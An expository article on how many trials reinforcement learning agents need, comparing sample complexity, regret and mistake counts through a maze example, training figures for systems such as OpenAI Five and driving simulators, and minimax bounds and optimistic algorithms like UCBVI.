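# How many trials reinforcement learning needs, how many mistakes it makes, and what this means where mistakes are severe

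## What is counted when an agent learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) lists superhuman play at Go, robotic manipulation and the reasoning abilities of large language models among the method's successes.

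The consequences of trial and error depend a good deal on where the agent learns. A program that plays Go against itself can lose a million games without harming anyone. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name clinical trials and autonomous systems as settings where gathering data is expensive, slow or dangerous. In such settings, both the number of trials the agent needs and what goes wrong during them matter, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

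### A small maze

In a simple example, an agent learns to cross a maze of 100 squares, ten by ten. It starts each attempt in one corner, and the exit is in the opposite corner, 18 moves away by the shortest route. At each step the agent tries to move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so one time in ten the move fails and the agent stays where it is. Reaching the exit brings a reward of 1, and everything else brings 0. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

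In standard terminology, the state is the square the agent stands on, and there are S = 100 states. The actions are the four moves, so A = 4. An interaction, or step, is one action together with the environment's response to it. An episode is one attempt from start to end, and the horizon is the number of steps it allows, here H = 20.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical description of such a task. Chi and colleagues define the fixed-horizon version as consisting of the states, the actions, the horizon, and, for each action in each state at each step, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state, the action and perhaps the step number. A designer can still model tasks where earlier events matter by writing the relevant history into the state, but this increases the number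 of states. If the maze had a locked door, the state would have to record whether the agent holds the key, and the 100 states would become 200.

A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state; under other policies, the agent chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The choice may also depend on the step. Suppose that a second exit near the start gave a reward of 0.3. On a square between the two exits, an agent with plenty of steps left should head for the far one, but with five steps left it may only be able to reach the near one.

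The value of a policy is the average total reward it collects per episode. Some deterministic policy always attains the highest possible value, so a learner can ignore random policies without lowering the value it can reach. In the maze with one exit, the best policy needs 18 successful moves out of 20, and each move succeeds nine times in ten. Its value is therefore about 0.68, which means that even an agent that always chooses correctly misses the exit in roughly one episode out of three.

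An agent that had a map of the walls and knew the failure rate of the floor could calculate this policy without any trials. *The Sample Complexity (with a Generative Model)*, a lecture by Kakade and Brantley from a Harvard course, separates that computational problem from the statistical problem of how many transitions a learner must observe when it does not know the MDP and can only sample from it.

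### What the agent gets to see

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, works from labelled examples. Somebody labels photographs "cat" or "dog", and a program learns a rule that predicts the label from the photograph. Kakade's (2003) doctoral thesis on how much data an agent must collect, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, gives several reasons why learning by trial and error is harder.

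An agent that learns by trial and error gathers its own training data, so what it observes depends on what it does. If it always turns left at the first fork in a maze, it can gather thousands of observations about the left half and none about the right. By contrast, a photograph classifier, even a poor one, has no influence on which photograph comes next.

Rewards also give less information than labels. A label gives the right answer even when the program guessed wrong, whereas a reward gives information only about the action the agent took. An agent that moves up and receives 0 learns nothing about what moving right would have brought. It learns little about moving up either, since the only reward in the maze comes at least 18 steps after the first decision, and a failed episode does not show which of the twenty moves caused the failure. Li treats supervised learning as the simplest case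 of reinforcement learning, with one step, two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. In that case, an agent that learns one label is wrong knows the other is right. It cannot make this inference with four actions and twenty steps. Longer tasks also amplify errors, because a wrong early move changes the situations the agent faces later.

Practice and performance are also hard to separate, because time the agent spends improving its policy is often time in which it does not use the best policy it has. Suppose that the agent in the maze with the second exit finds that exit early. It can keep going back and collect 0.3 nearly every time, which is called exploitation. Or it can spend episodes visiting new squares, most of which will bring nothing, on the chance of finding something better, which is called exploration. An agent that only explores never benefits from what it finds, but one that only exploits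 will keep collecting 0.3 and miss a policy that yields more than twice as much. Its records won't show this loss, because they cover only the places it has been.

The difficulty of exploration depends on how the agent can access its environment. In the hardest case that Kakade considers, the agent has one unbroken sequence of experience and can never be reset to the start. Exploration is easiest with a simulator, a program that imitates the environment. In the theoretical literature, a simulator (or "generative model") takes any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. A learner with a simulator of the maze can place the agent on the 57th square and record what happens when it tries to move right, without first finding a way there. Li also describes a weaker kind of simulator that can return only to states the agent has already visited.

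Learning in episodes lies in between. The agent has to walk to any place it needs to learn about, but every 20 steps it goes back to its starting corner. This convention is so common that it is easy to overlook its assumption that somebody can restore the starting position after any failure. That is possible in a maze, but not after some of the mistakes that matter most.

In chess, Go or backgammon, the programmer knows all the rules, so the simulator is exact. Kakade points out that the number of simulated steps then measures computation, because nothing about the environment is unknown. When the environment's dynamics are unknown, each real interaction provides information that the agent could not get by computing.

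### Three quantities that come apart

Sample complexity is the number of interactions or episodes that a learner needs before it can identify, with a stated confidence, a policy whose value is within a stated distance ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, a learner in the one-exit maze has to find a policy that reaches the exit in at least 58% of episodes. Sample complexity does not measure what happens to the agent during learning. Authors count samples in different units. Li counts a transition as one sample when the learner has a full simulator, and an episode as one sample when the agent must act from the start. Chi and colleagues multiply the number of episodes by the horizon. A thousand full-length episodes in the maze are 20,000 interactions.

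Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with a reference policy followed from the start. If V* is the value of the best policy and V_k the value of the policy that the agent follows in episode k, then after K episodes

Regret(K) = (V* − V_1) + (V* − V_2) + … + (V* − V_K).

An agent whose policy reached the exit half as often as the best one for 100 episodes would have a regret of about 34.

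Each mistake counts once, however large the loss. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, count the episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best. Kakade counts the single steps at which the agent's expected future reward falls short by more than ε, and calls this the "sample complexity of exploration", a misleading name for a count of mistakes. Under both definitions, a mistake depends on the agent's policy and not on the outcome. An agent that follows the best policy in the maze but runs out of steps because the floor is slippery has made no mistake, while one that reaches the goal by luck with a reckless policy has still made one.

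*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives two examples that show why sample complexity and regret need separate names. Both concern the bandit, the simplest form of the problem, which has one state and only requires the learner to find out which of several actions gives the most reward. A cosmetics firm that tests several creams before launching one cares only about the cream it launches. A doctor comparing treatments for a severe disease is treating patients during the trial, so every wrong choice counts.

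Suppose a tester tries ten options on 100 people each, and one option works for 70% of people while the other nine work for 50%. Nine hundred people get an inferior option, so the expected regret is 900 × 0.2 = 180. The schedule, the data and the quality of the final choice are the same for the firm and the trial, but the firm's regret is 180 volunteers with slightly dry skin, while the trial's is 180 patients who did not recover but would have on the best treatment.

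Bubeck and colleagues prove that, in the long run, keeping regret as low as possible conflicts with making the best final choice. A method with the lowest possible regret tries each inferior option a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the total number of tests, so it gathers little evidence about these options. The expected error of its final recommendation therefore shrinks no faster than a power of the number of tests, whereas testing all options equally makes the error shrink exponentially. Low regret can still limit the error. If the learner recommends each option with probability equal to its share of the tests, the expected error equals the average regret per test. With a small or moderate number of tests, some low-regret methods also made a better final choice than equal testing did.

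Two agents can also have the same regret but make different numbers of mistakes. Suppose that, over 1,000 episodes, one agent loses 0.5 per episode for the first 20 and nothing after that, while another loses 0.01 in every episode. Each has a regret of 10. If a mistake means a loss of more than 0.05, the first agent has made 20 mistakes and the second none. If it means a loss of more than 0.005, the first has still made 20, but the second has made 1,000. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a regret bound does not show whether there were a few severe complications or many minor side effects.

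A bound on mistakes also ignores losses within ε, however often they recur. Many algorithms with such a bound stop learning once they have a policy within ε of the best. If ε is 0.1 and an agent stops 0.05 short of the best, it makes no further mistakes, but a million more episodes add 50,000 to its regret. Dann and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee, on every problem, both a limited number of mistakes for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Even with only two actions, a learner must at some point stop trying the one that looks worse to keep the number of mistakes finite. There is always a small chance that the action looked worse through bad luck, and in that case the learner loses the same amount in every episode from then on. They propose a guarantee that fails with a small, fixed probability and otherwise limits the number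 of mistakes at every ε at once, which also limits the regret.

The severity of a mistake affects these counts only through the reward. Theorists usually rescale rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. If 0 stands for a fatal crash and 1 for a safe arrival, a policy within 0.01 of the best may still have a crash probability one percentage point higher, and the formula does not determine whether such a policy is good.

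### The number of possible behaviours

The maze has 100 states (one per square), 4 actions and 20 steps. A deterministic policy that can vary from step to step assigns an action to each of the 100 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of square and step, so there are 4²⁰⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10¹²⁰⁴. If the agent had to take the same action on a given square at every step, there would still be 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

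The larger figure counts some policies separately even though they always produce the same behavior. The agent always starts in its corner, so the actions a policy assigns to the other 99 squares on the first step make no difference. From a fixed corner, the agent can reach at most 1,100 of the 2,000 combinations of square and step. Counting only the choices for those leaves 4¹¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁶², which is still far too many to try one by one.

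One way to find the best policy is to try every policy often enough to average out the luck, then keep the best. Li estimates that this takes roughly the number of policies divided by ε² episodes, or about 10¹²⁰⁶ for the maze when ε = 0.1. For MDPs small enough to write out as a table, some algorithms need only about the number of state-action pairs divided by ε², and in the worst case no method does much better. In that formula, the same square at two different steps counts as two states, so the maze has 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 pairs and needs roughly 800,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even if the agent switched to a new policy after every episode, it would try fewer than a million of the 10¹²⁰⁴ policies in that time, so it would have to rule out practically all the others without following them.

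## How many interactions have trained agents needed?

The estimate for the small maze, 800,000 episodes of 20 steps each, comes to 16 million interactions. Agents that learned to play video games, turn a Rubik's Cube or drive in a simulator have used between about 50 million and 10 trillion.

The early records come from games. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind's DQN learned Atari video games from the images on the screen. Of DeepMind's later programs, AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II after first imitating human players. OpenAI then trained at a larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with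 a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanical hand that practised only in simulation.

More recent runs of this size come from driving simulators, in which many copies of one policy share the road and all contribute experience. The largest driving run in the table below used Apple's simulator Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer steps for short traffic scenes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to be tested among unfamiliar drivers. For the four oldest systems, the table gives the usually quoted counts.

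| System | Year | Task | Actions per step | Interactions or simulated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1992–95 | Backgammon | About 20 per dice roll | 1.5 million games | Close to the best human players |
| DQN | 2015 | 49 Atari games, each learned separately | 4 to 18 | 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play | At least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games |
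| AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) | 2017 | Go | About 250 | 4.9 million games | Won 100–0 against the program that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaStar (first version) | 2019 | StarCraft II | About 10²⁶ | Up to 200 years per agent | Beat two professionals 5–0 |
| OpenAI Five | 2018–19 | Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 40,000 years | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| OpenAI's robot hand | 2019 | Turning a Rubik's Cube | 11 settings for each of 20 joints | About 13,000 years | Solved a real cube with a physical hand |
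| Agents of Cornelisse and colleagues | 2025 | Nine-second traffic scenes | 91 | 10⁹ steps, about 3 years | Reached the goal in 99.8% of new scenes |
| Gigaflow | 2025 | Driving through simulated towns | Driving controls | Over 10¹² steps, about 9,500 years | Beat specialised programs on three driving benchmarks |
| Agents of Distelzweig and colleagues | 2026 | Recorded traffic scenes | Pairs of acceleration and steering | 10¹¹ steps, about 317 years | Rarely hit copies of themselves, hit other traffic more often |

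### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. A game lasts around 45 minutes and runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so a game took about 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues compare this with 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At a typical step, the program chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the character it controlled, whereas a player has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Each team sees only the area around its own units, so the program also had to play without seeing most of the map.

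During training, many machines played games while others used the results to adjust the neural network that chose the actions. The newest policy played itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the rest. Adjustments came about every two seconds, and each used a batch of 1 to 3 million steps, as many as 50 to 150 complete games contain. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version.

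The total of 40,000 years comes from Akkaya and colleagues and can be roughly checked against the Dota team's records. The team recorded about 220,000 training iterations by April 2019, with 32 adjustments in each. At 1 to 3 million steps per adjustment, that makes 7 to 21 trillion steps. Each step covers 0.133 seconds of the game, so this is 30,000 to 90,000 years of play. The 40,000-year total falls within this range and corresponds to about 9.5 trillion steps.

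Berner and colleagues compared their training run with that of AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program that learned partly from human games. They used batches 50 to 150 times as large and a neural network 20 times as large, and trained for 25 times as long. These ratios describe the scale of the computation but don't give the ratio of games played, which would also depend on how often each program adjusted its network.

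During the ten months of training on Dota 2, the team changed the network, the inputs and the version of the game more than twenty times, and carried the half-trained agent over each time. They then trained a second agent from scratch in the final set-up. It took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. The team stopped there because they had only wanted to confirm that the final set-up could reproduce the first agent's skill, although they believed the second agent would have kept improving. I would therefore be wary of any single number for how much training Dota 2 needs, even for the reduced game that OpenAI Five played, with 17 of the 117 characters and hand-written rules for buying items.

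### From a billion steps to a trillion

A billion steps is a small training run by current standards. Cornelisse and colleagues report a run of that size, which took a day on one graphics processor. Their agents act ten times a second, so a billion steps is about three years of driving, in scenes of at most nine seconds. (Their overview of the method gives 2 billion steps, or about six years.) The run of Distelzweig and colleagues was 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or 317 years.

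Gigaflow's trillion steps add up to 9,500 years of driving because its steps are longer. The simulator produces 4.4 billion steps per hour, equal to 42 years of driving, so each step covers about 0.3 seconds. The whole run finished in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The 9,500 years are the combined driving time from tens of thousands of simulated worlds that ran side by side, with up to 150 road users in each, and one network learned from them all.

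Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy at intermediate stages of training. It learned the basics early, and nearly all of its experience went into learning the last skills. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 10⁸ steps, nearly a year of driving, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. After 10⁹, they drove forward and avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. They began to merge at around 5 × 10⁹ steps and did so reliably only by 10¹¹. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took 10¹² steps.

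Such a run would be too dangerous on real roads. Gigaflow's agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, so they would have had about 1,900 crashes over that distance, and a beginner that learns by crashing would have had many more. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an August 2026 attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, also assumes that learning to drive this way takes more experience than anyone can safely collect on the road. It reports that its agents performed worse than Gigaflow's, so training for the published distance does not guarantee the same results with a different set-up.

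Simulated steps keep getting faster to compute. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving simulator that runs 2.8 million steps per second on eight graphics processors. At that speed, it can simulate 317 years of driving in about ten hours.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The rows differ partly because they count different things. DQN's 200 million frames contain only 50 million decisions, because the agent repeated each chosen action for four frames. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain roughly 735 million moves, at 150 moves per game. But the program simulated about 1,600 continuations before each move, and counting those as interactions brings the total to more than a trillion. Driving researchers count a step for every car, whereas the Dota team counted one step for all five characters. Counted per character, OpenAI Five's 9.5 trillion steps become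 about 47 trillion.

Kilometres are also an inconsistent measure of interactions. Gigaflow's agents had covered 3 million kilometres after 10¹⁰ steps and 1.6 billion kilometres after 10¹², so the average distance per step rose from 0.3 metres to 1.6 metres.

The tasks also differ in how much the designers left for the agent to learn. The robot hand has by far the most combinations of actions of any system with a known number of joints and settings (11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰), but its agent learned only how to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube without dropping it. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The agent's 13,000 years of simulated experience include months in which the team was still changing the simulation and the network, much as with OpenAI Five.

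Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents for 24 hours, and the agents were still improving slowly in the last four. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains agents to drive from camera images, reports gains in proportion to the amount of experience. However, Distelzweig and colleagues found that more training steps did not steadily reduce collisions with a kind of traffic that was absent from training. A longer run may therefore improve one measure of driving without improving another.

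Each of these counts is the number of interactions a team used to reach a result it considered good enough, or the number it had the resources to run. None is a sample complexity as defined earlier, because that requires a stated distance from the best possible policy, and nobody knows the value of the best policy for Dota 2 or for city traffic.

Teams with a fast simulator also have little reason to limit how many steps they use. Wu and colleagues say that they give up efficiency in samples to gain efficiency in computation. Gigaflow skips up to 80% of its steps when it adjusts the network, since the network has little left to learn from ordinary driving in a straight line. In early tests for OpenAI Five, training with a batch eight times as large reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as many steps. The Dota team accepted the extra steps to save months.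 They also used each step only about once, because using it two or three times made learning half as fast. Other methods, which a later section covers, reuse data heavily and need far less of it.

### Compared with human practice

The professional tester whose scores DeepMind used to judge DQN had practised each Atari game for about two hours. DQN practised each game for 38 days, or more than 900 hours, which is over 450 times as long.

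The gap is wider for Dota 2. Someone who played ten hours a day from the game's release in 2013 until the championship match in 2019 would have accumulated about 2.4 years of continuous play. OpenAI Five's 40,000 years are about 17,000 times that. For driving, suppose a learner needs 100 hours at the wheel, which is 3.6 million steps of a tenth of a second. The billion-step agents used about 280 times as many steps, and the agents with 10¹¹ steps used about 28,000 times as many.

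These ratios count only practice at the task itself, but people start with relevant knowledge. A learner driver already knows that cars are solid, that they keep existing when a lorry hides them, and that a child near a ball may run into the road. She has watched traffic for years as a passenger and a pedestrian. An instructor can tell her that red means stop, so she doesn't have to infer it from penalties. The networks in the driving simulators began with random settings and had to learn from rewards that leaving the road was bad.

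A crude way to include this earlier life is to count every waking hour. At 16 hours a day, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 99,000 hours, or 3.6 billion tenths of a second. That is more than the shortest driving run in the table and about one twenty-eighth of the 10¹¹-step run. The comparison favors the agents in one respect, since their simulators directly supplied the positions and speeds of nearby cars, while a person has to learn to see. It disadvantages them in another, because hardly any of the person's waking hours involved driving and because human brains also carry the results of evolution. Nobody has a good way to convert the contribution of evolution into a number of interactions.

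A trained policy can also be copied, whereas each person has to practise separately. Gigaflow's 9,500 years are about 83 million hours. If a million cars ran the resulting policy, that would be about 83 hours of training per car, slightly less than the learner's 100.

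## How must the number of trials grow with situations, actions and steps?

Theorists ask how many trials the best possible learner would need on the hardest task of a given size, whereas the interaction counts of trained agents record what particular teams used. A lower bound proves that no learner can succeed with fewer trials, and an algorithm with a matching guarantee proves that no more are necessary. Theorists call this number minimax because it is the smallest number of trials that any learner can guarantee will be enough in the worst case. For tasks small enough to write out as a table, the lower bounds and the guarantees now largely match, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

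### From two actions to a whole task

Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. After 20 tries of each, the agent should expect 10 and 12 successes, but luck typically moves each count by about two, so the worse action often looks better. After 200 tries of each, the expected counts are 100 and 120, and luck typically moves each by only about seven. The expected difference in successes grows in proportion to the number of tries, while the effect of luck grows with its square root, so the agent needs on the order of 1/ε² tries to distinguish success rates that differ by ε. If the gap were one percentage point instead of ten, the agent would need about 20,000 tries of each action to be as confident as it was after 200.

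Each additional action needs its own tests, because a reward gives information only about the action taken. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) proves this for a bandit with A actions, where one action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2. On at least one such problem, any method picks the wrong action at least a third of the time unless it collects at least A/(70ε²) samples. With four actions and ε = 0.1, this bound is only six samples, so it is much more useful for showing how the number of samples grows than for estimating how many are needed.

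More states multiply the number of trials again. An agent might face 100 rooms with four levers each, where every episode starts in a random room and trying the levers in one room reveals nothing about those in another. To choose well on average, the agent has to repeat the four-way comparison in most of the rooms, so it needs on the order of SA/ε² trials.

Delayed reward adds factors of H to the number of trials needed. An action early in an episode may lead to a situation that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to one that gives none. Over 20 steps, raising the chance of reaching the good situation by five percentage points raises the expected total reward by about 1. To get within ε of the best total, the agent must therefore detect differences in probability as small as ε/H, which takes H²/ε² tries.

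The number of episodes grows by another factor of H if the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state) may change from step to step. The same move on the same square could then be good at step 3 and bad at step 4, so the agent has to test it separately at each step. Altogether, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH²/ε² if the dynamics are the same at every step.

### A tree with one better choice

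Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, turn this reasoning into a proof. In their hard task, the agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for a limited time. When it leaves, it enters a tree in which each action leads down a different branch. At the bottom, it takes one more action, which sends it to either a good state or a bad state, and it stays there until the end. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Rewards begin late enough that waiting does not reduce the total reward it can receive.

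Almost every choice gives the agent an even chance of reaching the good state. Only one combination of arrival time, position at the bottom of the tree and final action gives it a slightly better chance. Each episode tests one combination and gives no information about the others.

A version close in size to the maze has 88 states, four actions and 20 steps. The tree has 64 end points, and the agent can arrive at any of six steps, which makes 6 × 64 × 4 = 1,536 combinations of arrival step, end point and action. The good state gives a reward of 1 on each of the last ten steps. If the hidden combination raises the chance of reaching that state from 50% to 70%, the best policy averages a total reward of 7, and a policy that always misses the combination averages 5. To come within 1 of the best, a learner must return a policy that uses the hidden combination more than half the time.

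The proof also uses a task of the same shape in which no combination is better. Every policy is equally good there, but a learner that guarantees success on all 1,536 tasks with a hidden combination has to rule out each one before it stops. The proof measures evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. One test provides at most 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 units of evidence, and a learner that must succeed 95% of the time needs about 2.3 units for each combination. It therefore needs at least 14 tests per combination, or about 22,000 episodes in total.

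The general result follows from the same argument. The number of combinations is proportional to SAH, and each needs a number of tests proportional to H²/ε², so the total is proportional to SAH³/ε². If the dynamics cannot change from step to step, the proof omits the waiting state, which removes one factor of H.

The tree must also be shallow enough for the agent to reach the bottom within a third of the episode. If the task has too many states for that, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues replace S in the formula with a number that grows roughly as A^(H/3). The bound then grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next section covers this danger using a task built like a combination lock.

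### What doubling does to the maze

If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the maximum return in the maze is 20, and 5% of that is ε = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 100 × 4 × 20³ / 1² = 3.2 million episodes, or 64 million interactions.

The total reward in the actual maze is at most 1 per episode, but the number of episodes needed is the same as long as ε is the same share of the maximum. With the total scaled to 1, the formula becomes SAH/ε², and ε = 0.05 again gives 3.2 million. The earlier estimate of 800,000 episodes came from the same formula with ε at 10%. If the learner can use the fact that the floor behaves the same way at every step, the formula that requires fewer episodes applies and gives 160,000 at 5%.

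The table shows what happens when one quantity doubles. In the columns with fixed ε, the learner must still come within one unit of reward of the best policy. In the others, it must come within 5% of the maximum return.

| Task | Dynamics may change, ε fixed | Dynamics may change, ε at 5% | Same dynamics, ε fixed | Same dynamics, ε at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 3.2 million episodes | 3.2 million | 160,000 | 160,000 |
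| 200 states | 6.4 million | 6.4 million | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 8 actions | 6.4 million | 6.4 million | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 40 steps | 25.6 million | 6.4 million | 640,000 | 160,000 |

Doubling H also doubles the number of steps in each episode, so with changing dynamics the total number of interactions grows by a factor of 16 if ε is fixed and by a factor of 4 if ε is a share of the return.

Which column applies depends on whether the loss the designer will accept grows with the number of steps. A shop that tolerates a 5% shortfall in sales can let ε grow with the length of the working day. If the loss is a fatal crash, the fixed column applies, because a trip that takes twice as long does not make twice the risk acceptable. In every column, cutting ε from 5% to 1% of the return multiplies the number of trials needed by 25.

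The estimate is proportional to S, the number of states, but S can itself grow exponentially. Each yes-or-no fact the learner must keep track of doubles S, as the key to the locked door did. Ten such facts would raise the estimate for the maze from 3.2 million episodes to about 3.3 billion.

### Optimism and the matching guarantee

Over T steps, the minimax regret is of order √(HSAT) when the dynamics are the same at every step and √(H²SAT) when they may change. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues write the second bound as √(H³SAT) because their T counts episodes rather than steps.

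For the maze with changing dynamics, the formula gives a regret of 3.2 million after 3.2 million episodes, or an average loss of 1 per episode. Four times as many episodes would double the regret and halve the average loss. As with the bandit, this average is the expected loss of a policy picked at random from those used, so a bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity.

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) presents UCBVI, an algorithm that comes close to the first bound. UCBVI keeps the agent exploring by having it treat each action as though it were as good as the data plausibly allow, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

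Before every episode, the algorithm estimates from its records how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then scores the actions, working backwards from the last step. An action's score is its immediate reward, plus the average score of the states it seems to lead to, plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. An action the agent has never tried gets the highest possible score, H. During the episode, the agent always takes the action with the highest score, then adds the new observations to its records afterwards.

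In the maze, an untried move on a distant square therefore raises the scores of the moves that lead towards that square, and the agent plans a route there. If the move is good, the agent has lost little by trying it. If not, the bonus shrinks until another action has a higher score. The agent doesn't need a separate schedule for exploration.

The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses. As long as every score is at least as high as the true value, the agent loses at most the amount by which its scores were too high in each episode, and the bonuses along its path roughly limit this amount. In the simpler version of UCBVI, the bonus after n tries is proportional to H/√n, so the bonuses over N tries of one action in one state add up to an amount proportional to H√N. The total over all SA state-action pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over them, and it is then proportional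 to H√(SAT).

This still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √H. Azar and colleagues remove this factor by basing the bonus on how much the value of the next state varies, which is often much less than the maximum H. The variances at the separate steps add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which cannot exceed H², whereas bounding the variance at each of the H steps separately by H² would give a total of H³. For the maze, this lowers the bound on the total variance from 8,000 to 400. The regret bound falls to order √(HSAT).

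Optimism remains a standard tool. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way of deliberately adding exploration to improve long-term performance. In posterior sampling, a competing method, the learner draws one plausible version of the environment at random before each episode and acts as if it were the true one.

### How far the guarantees reach

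UCBVI's guarantee reaches the optimal order only after about H³S³A steps, provided that SA is at least H. For the maze, that is 32 billion steps, or 1.6 billion episodes, whereas the formula for unchanging dynamics suggests 160,000 episodes. Before that point, a term that grows with S² dominates the bound. With Azar and colleagues' printed constants and 95% confidence, the bound is no better than the obvious limit of 20 per episode until about 4 trillion episodes. The algorithm may learn much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

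Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this initial requirement the burn-in cost. They list algorithms that have the optimal long-run order but very different burn-in costs. One requires S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes, about 10⁴⁹ for the maze. They then prove that a modified optimistic algorithm has no burn-in cost when the dynamics may change with the step. For every K, its regret after K episodes is of order √(SAH³K), or HK if that is smaller. This gives the SAH³/ε² episodes that match the lower bound.

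The result also limits how well any learner can be guaranteed to perform early on. The two expressions are equal at K = SAH, which is 8,000 episodes in the maze. With fewer episodes, there are tasks of this size on which every learner loses a constant share of the maximum reward, because it hasn't had time to test most of the combinations.

Ignoring logarithms leaves out a large factor here too. The bound of Zhang and colleagues has a logarithm to the fifth power under the square root. For the maze at 3.2 million episodes and 95% confidence, this factor is over ten million. The proof with the tree, meanwhile, guarantees only that a task of nearly the same size requires at least 22,000 episodes, less than a hundredth of what SAH³/ε² gives. So 3.2 million is a poor forecast for any particular maze. The formula is much more reliable for proportions, such as how the number of episodes needed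 doubles when the number of states doubles.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of transitions needed in the worst case is of the same order whether a simulator can place the agent on any square or the agent has to walk there from the start, provided that it explores well. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that reaches the √(H²SAT) order, although only after a burn-in period. The method updates its estimates of value directly, without keeping a full record of where each action leads. For the maze, it stores on the order of 8,000 numbers, compared with up to 800,000 for a method that estimates every transition at every step.

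### Why 10¹²⁰⁴ behaviours do not take 10¹²⁰⁴ trials

The maze has about 10¹²⁰⁴ deterministic policies, but the learner needs only millions of episodes according to the formula. The reason is easiest to see in a task with one step. Suppose a clinic sees 100 types of patient and can give each patient one of four treatments. A policy assigns a treatment to every type, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) policies. Theorists call this kind of task a contextual bandit, because the learner sees a context (here, the type of patient) before it acts.

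When a patient of type 12 recovers on treatment B, the clinic learns something about every policy that gives B to type 12, which is a quarter of all policies. If the clinic assigns treatments at random to 40,000 patients, each of the 10⁶⁰ policies matches the treatment given to about 10,000 of them. The clinic can estimate any policy's success rate from the patients whose treatment matched it, even though it never followed that policy.

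With so many policies, some might look good by luck. But the probability that a given policy's estimate is wrong by more than ε falls exponentially with the number of patients. If there are a thousand times as many policies, a fixed number of extra patients makes each error a thousand times less likely, which offsets the increase. The number of patients needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) proves a regret bound of order √(AT log N) for any set of N policies choosing among A actions over T rounds, apart from a small addition inside the logarithm and a lower-order term.

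For the clinic, the natural logarithm of 4¹⁰⁰ is about 139, so reaching an average loss of 0.1 per patient takes about 4 × 139 / 0.1² = 55,000 patients, ignoring constants. Testing each policy separately on 100 patients would take about 10⁶² patients. A table with 100 types and four treatments gives SA/ε² = 40,000, which is close to the result from the logarithmic formula. The results are similar because the logarithm of the number of policies, A^S, is S log A, which is proportional to the number of states.

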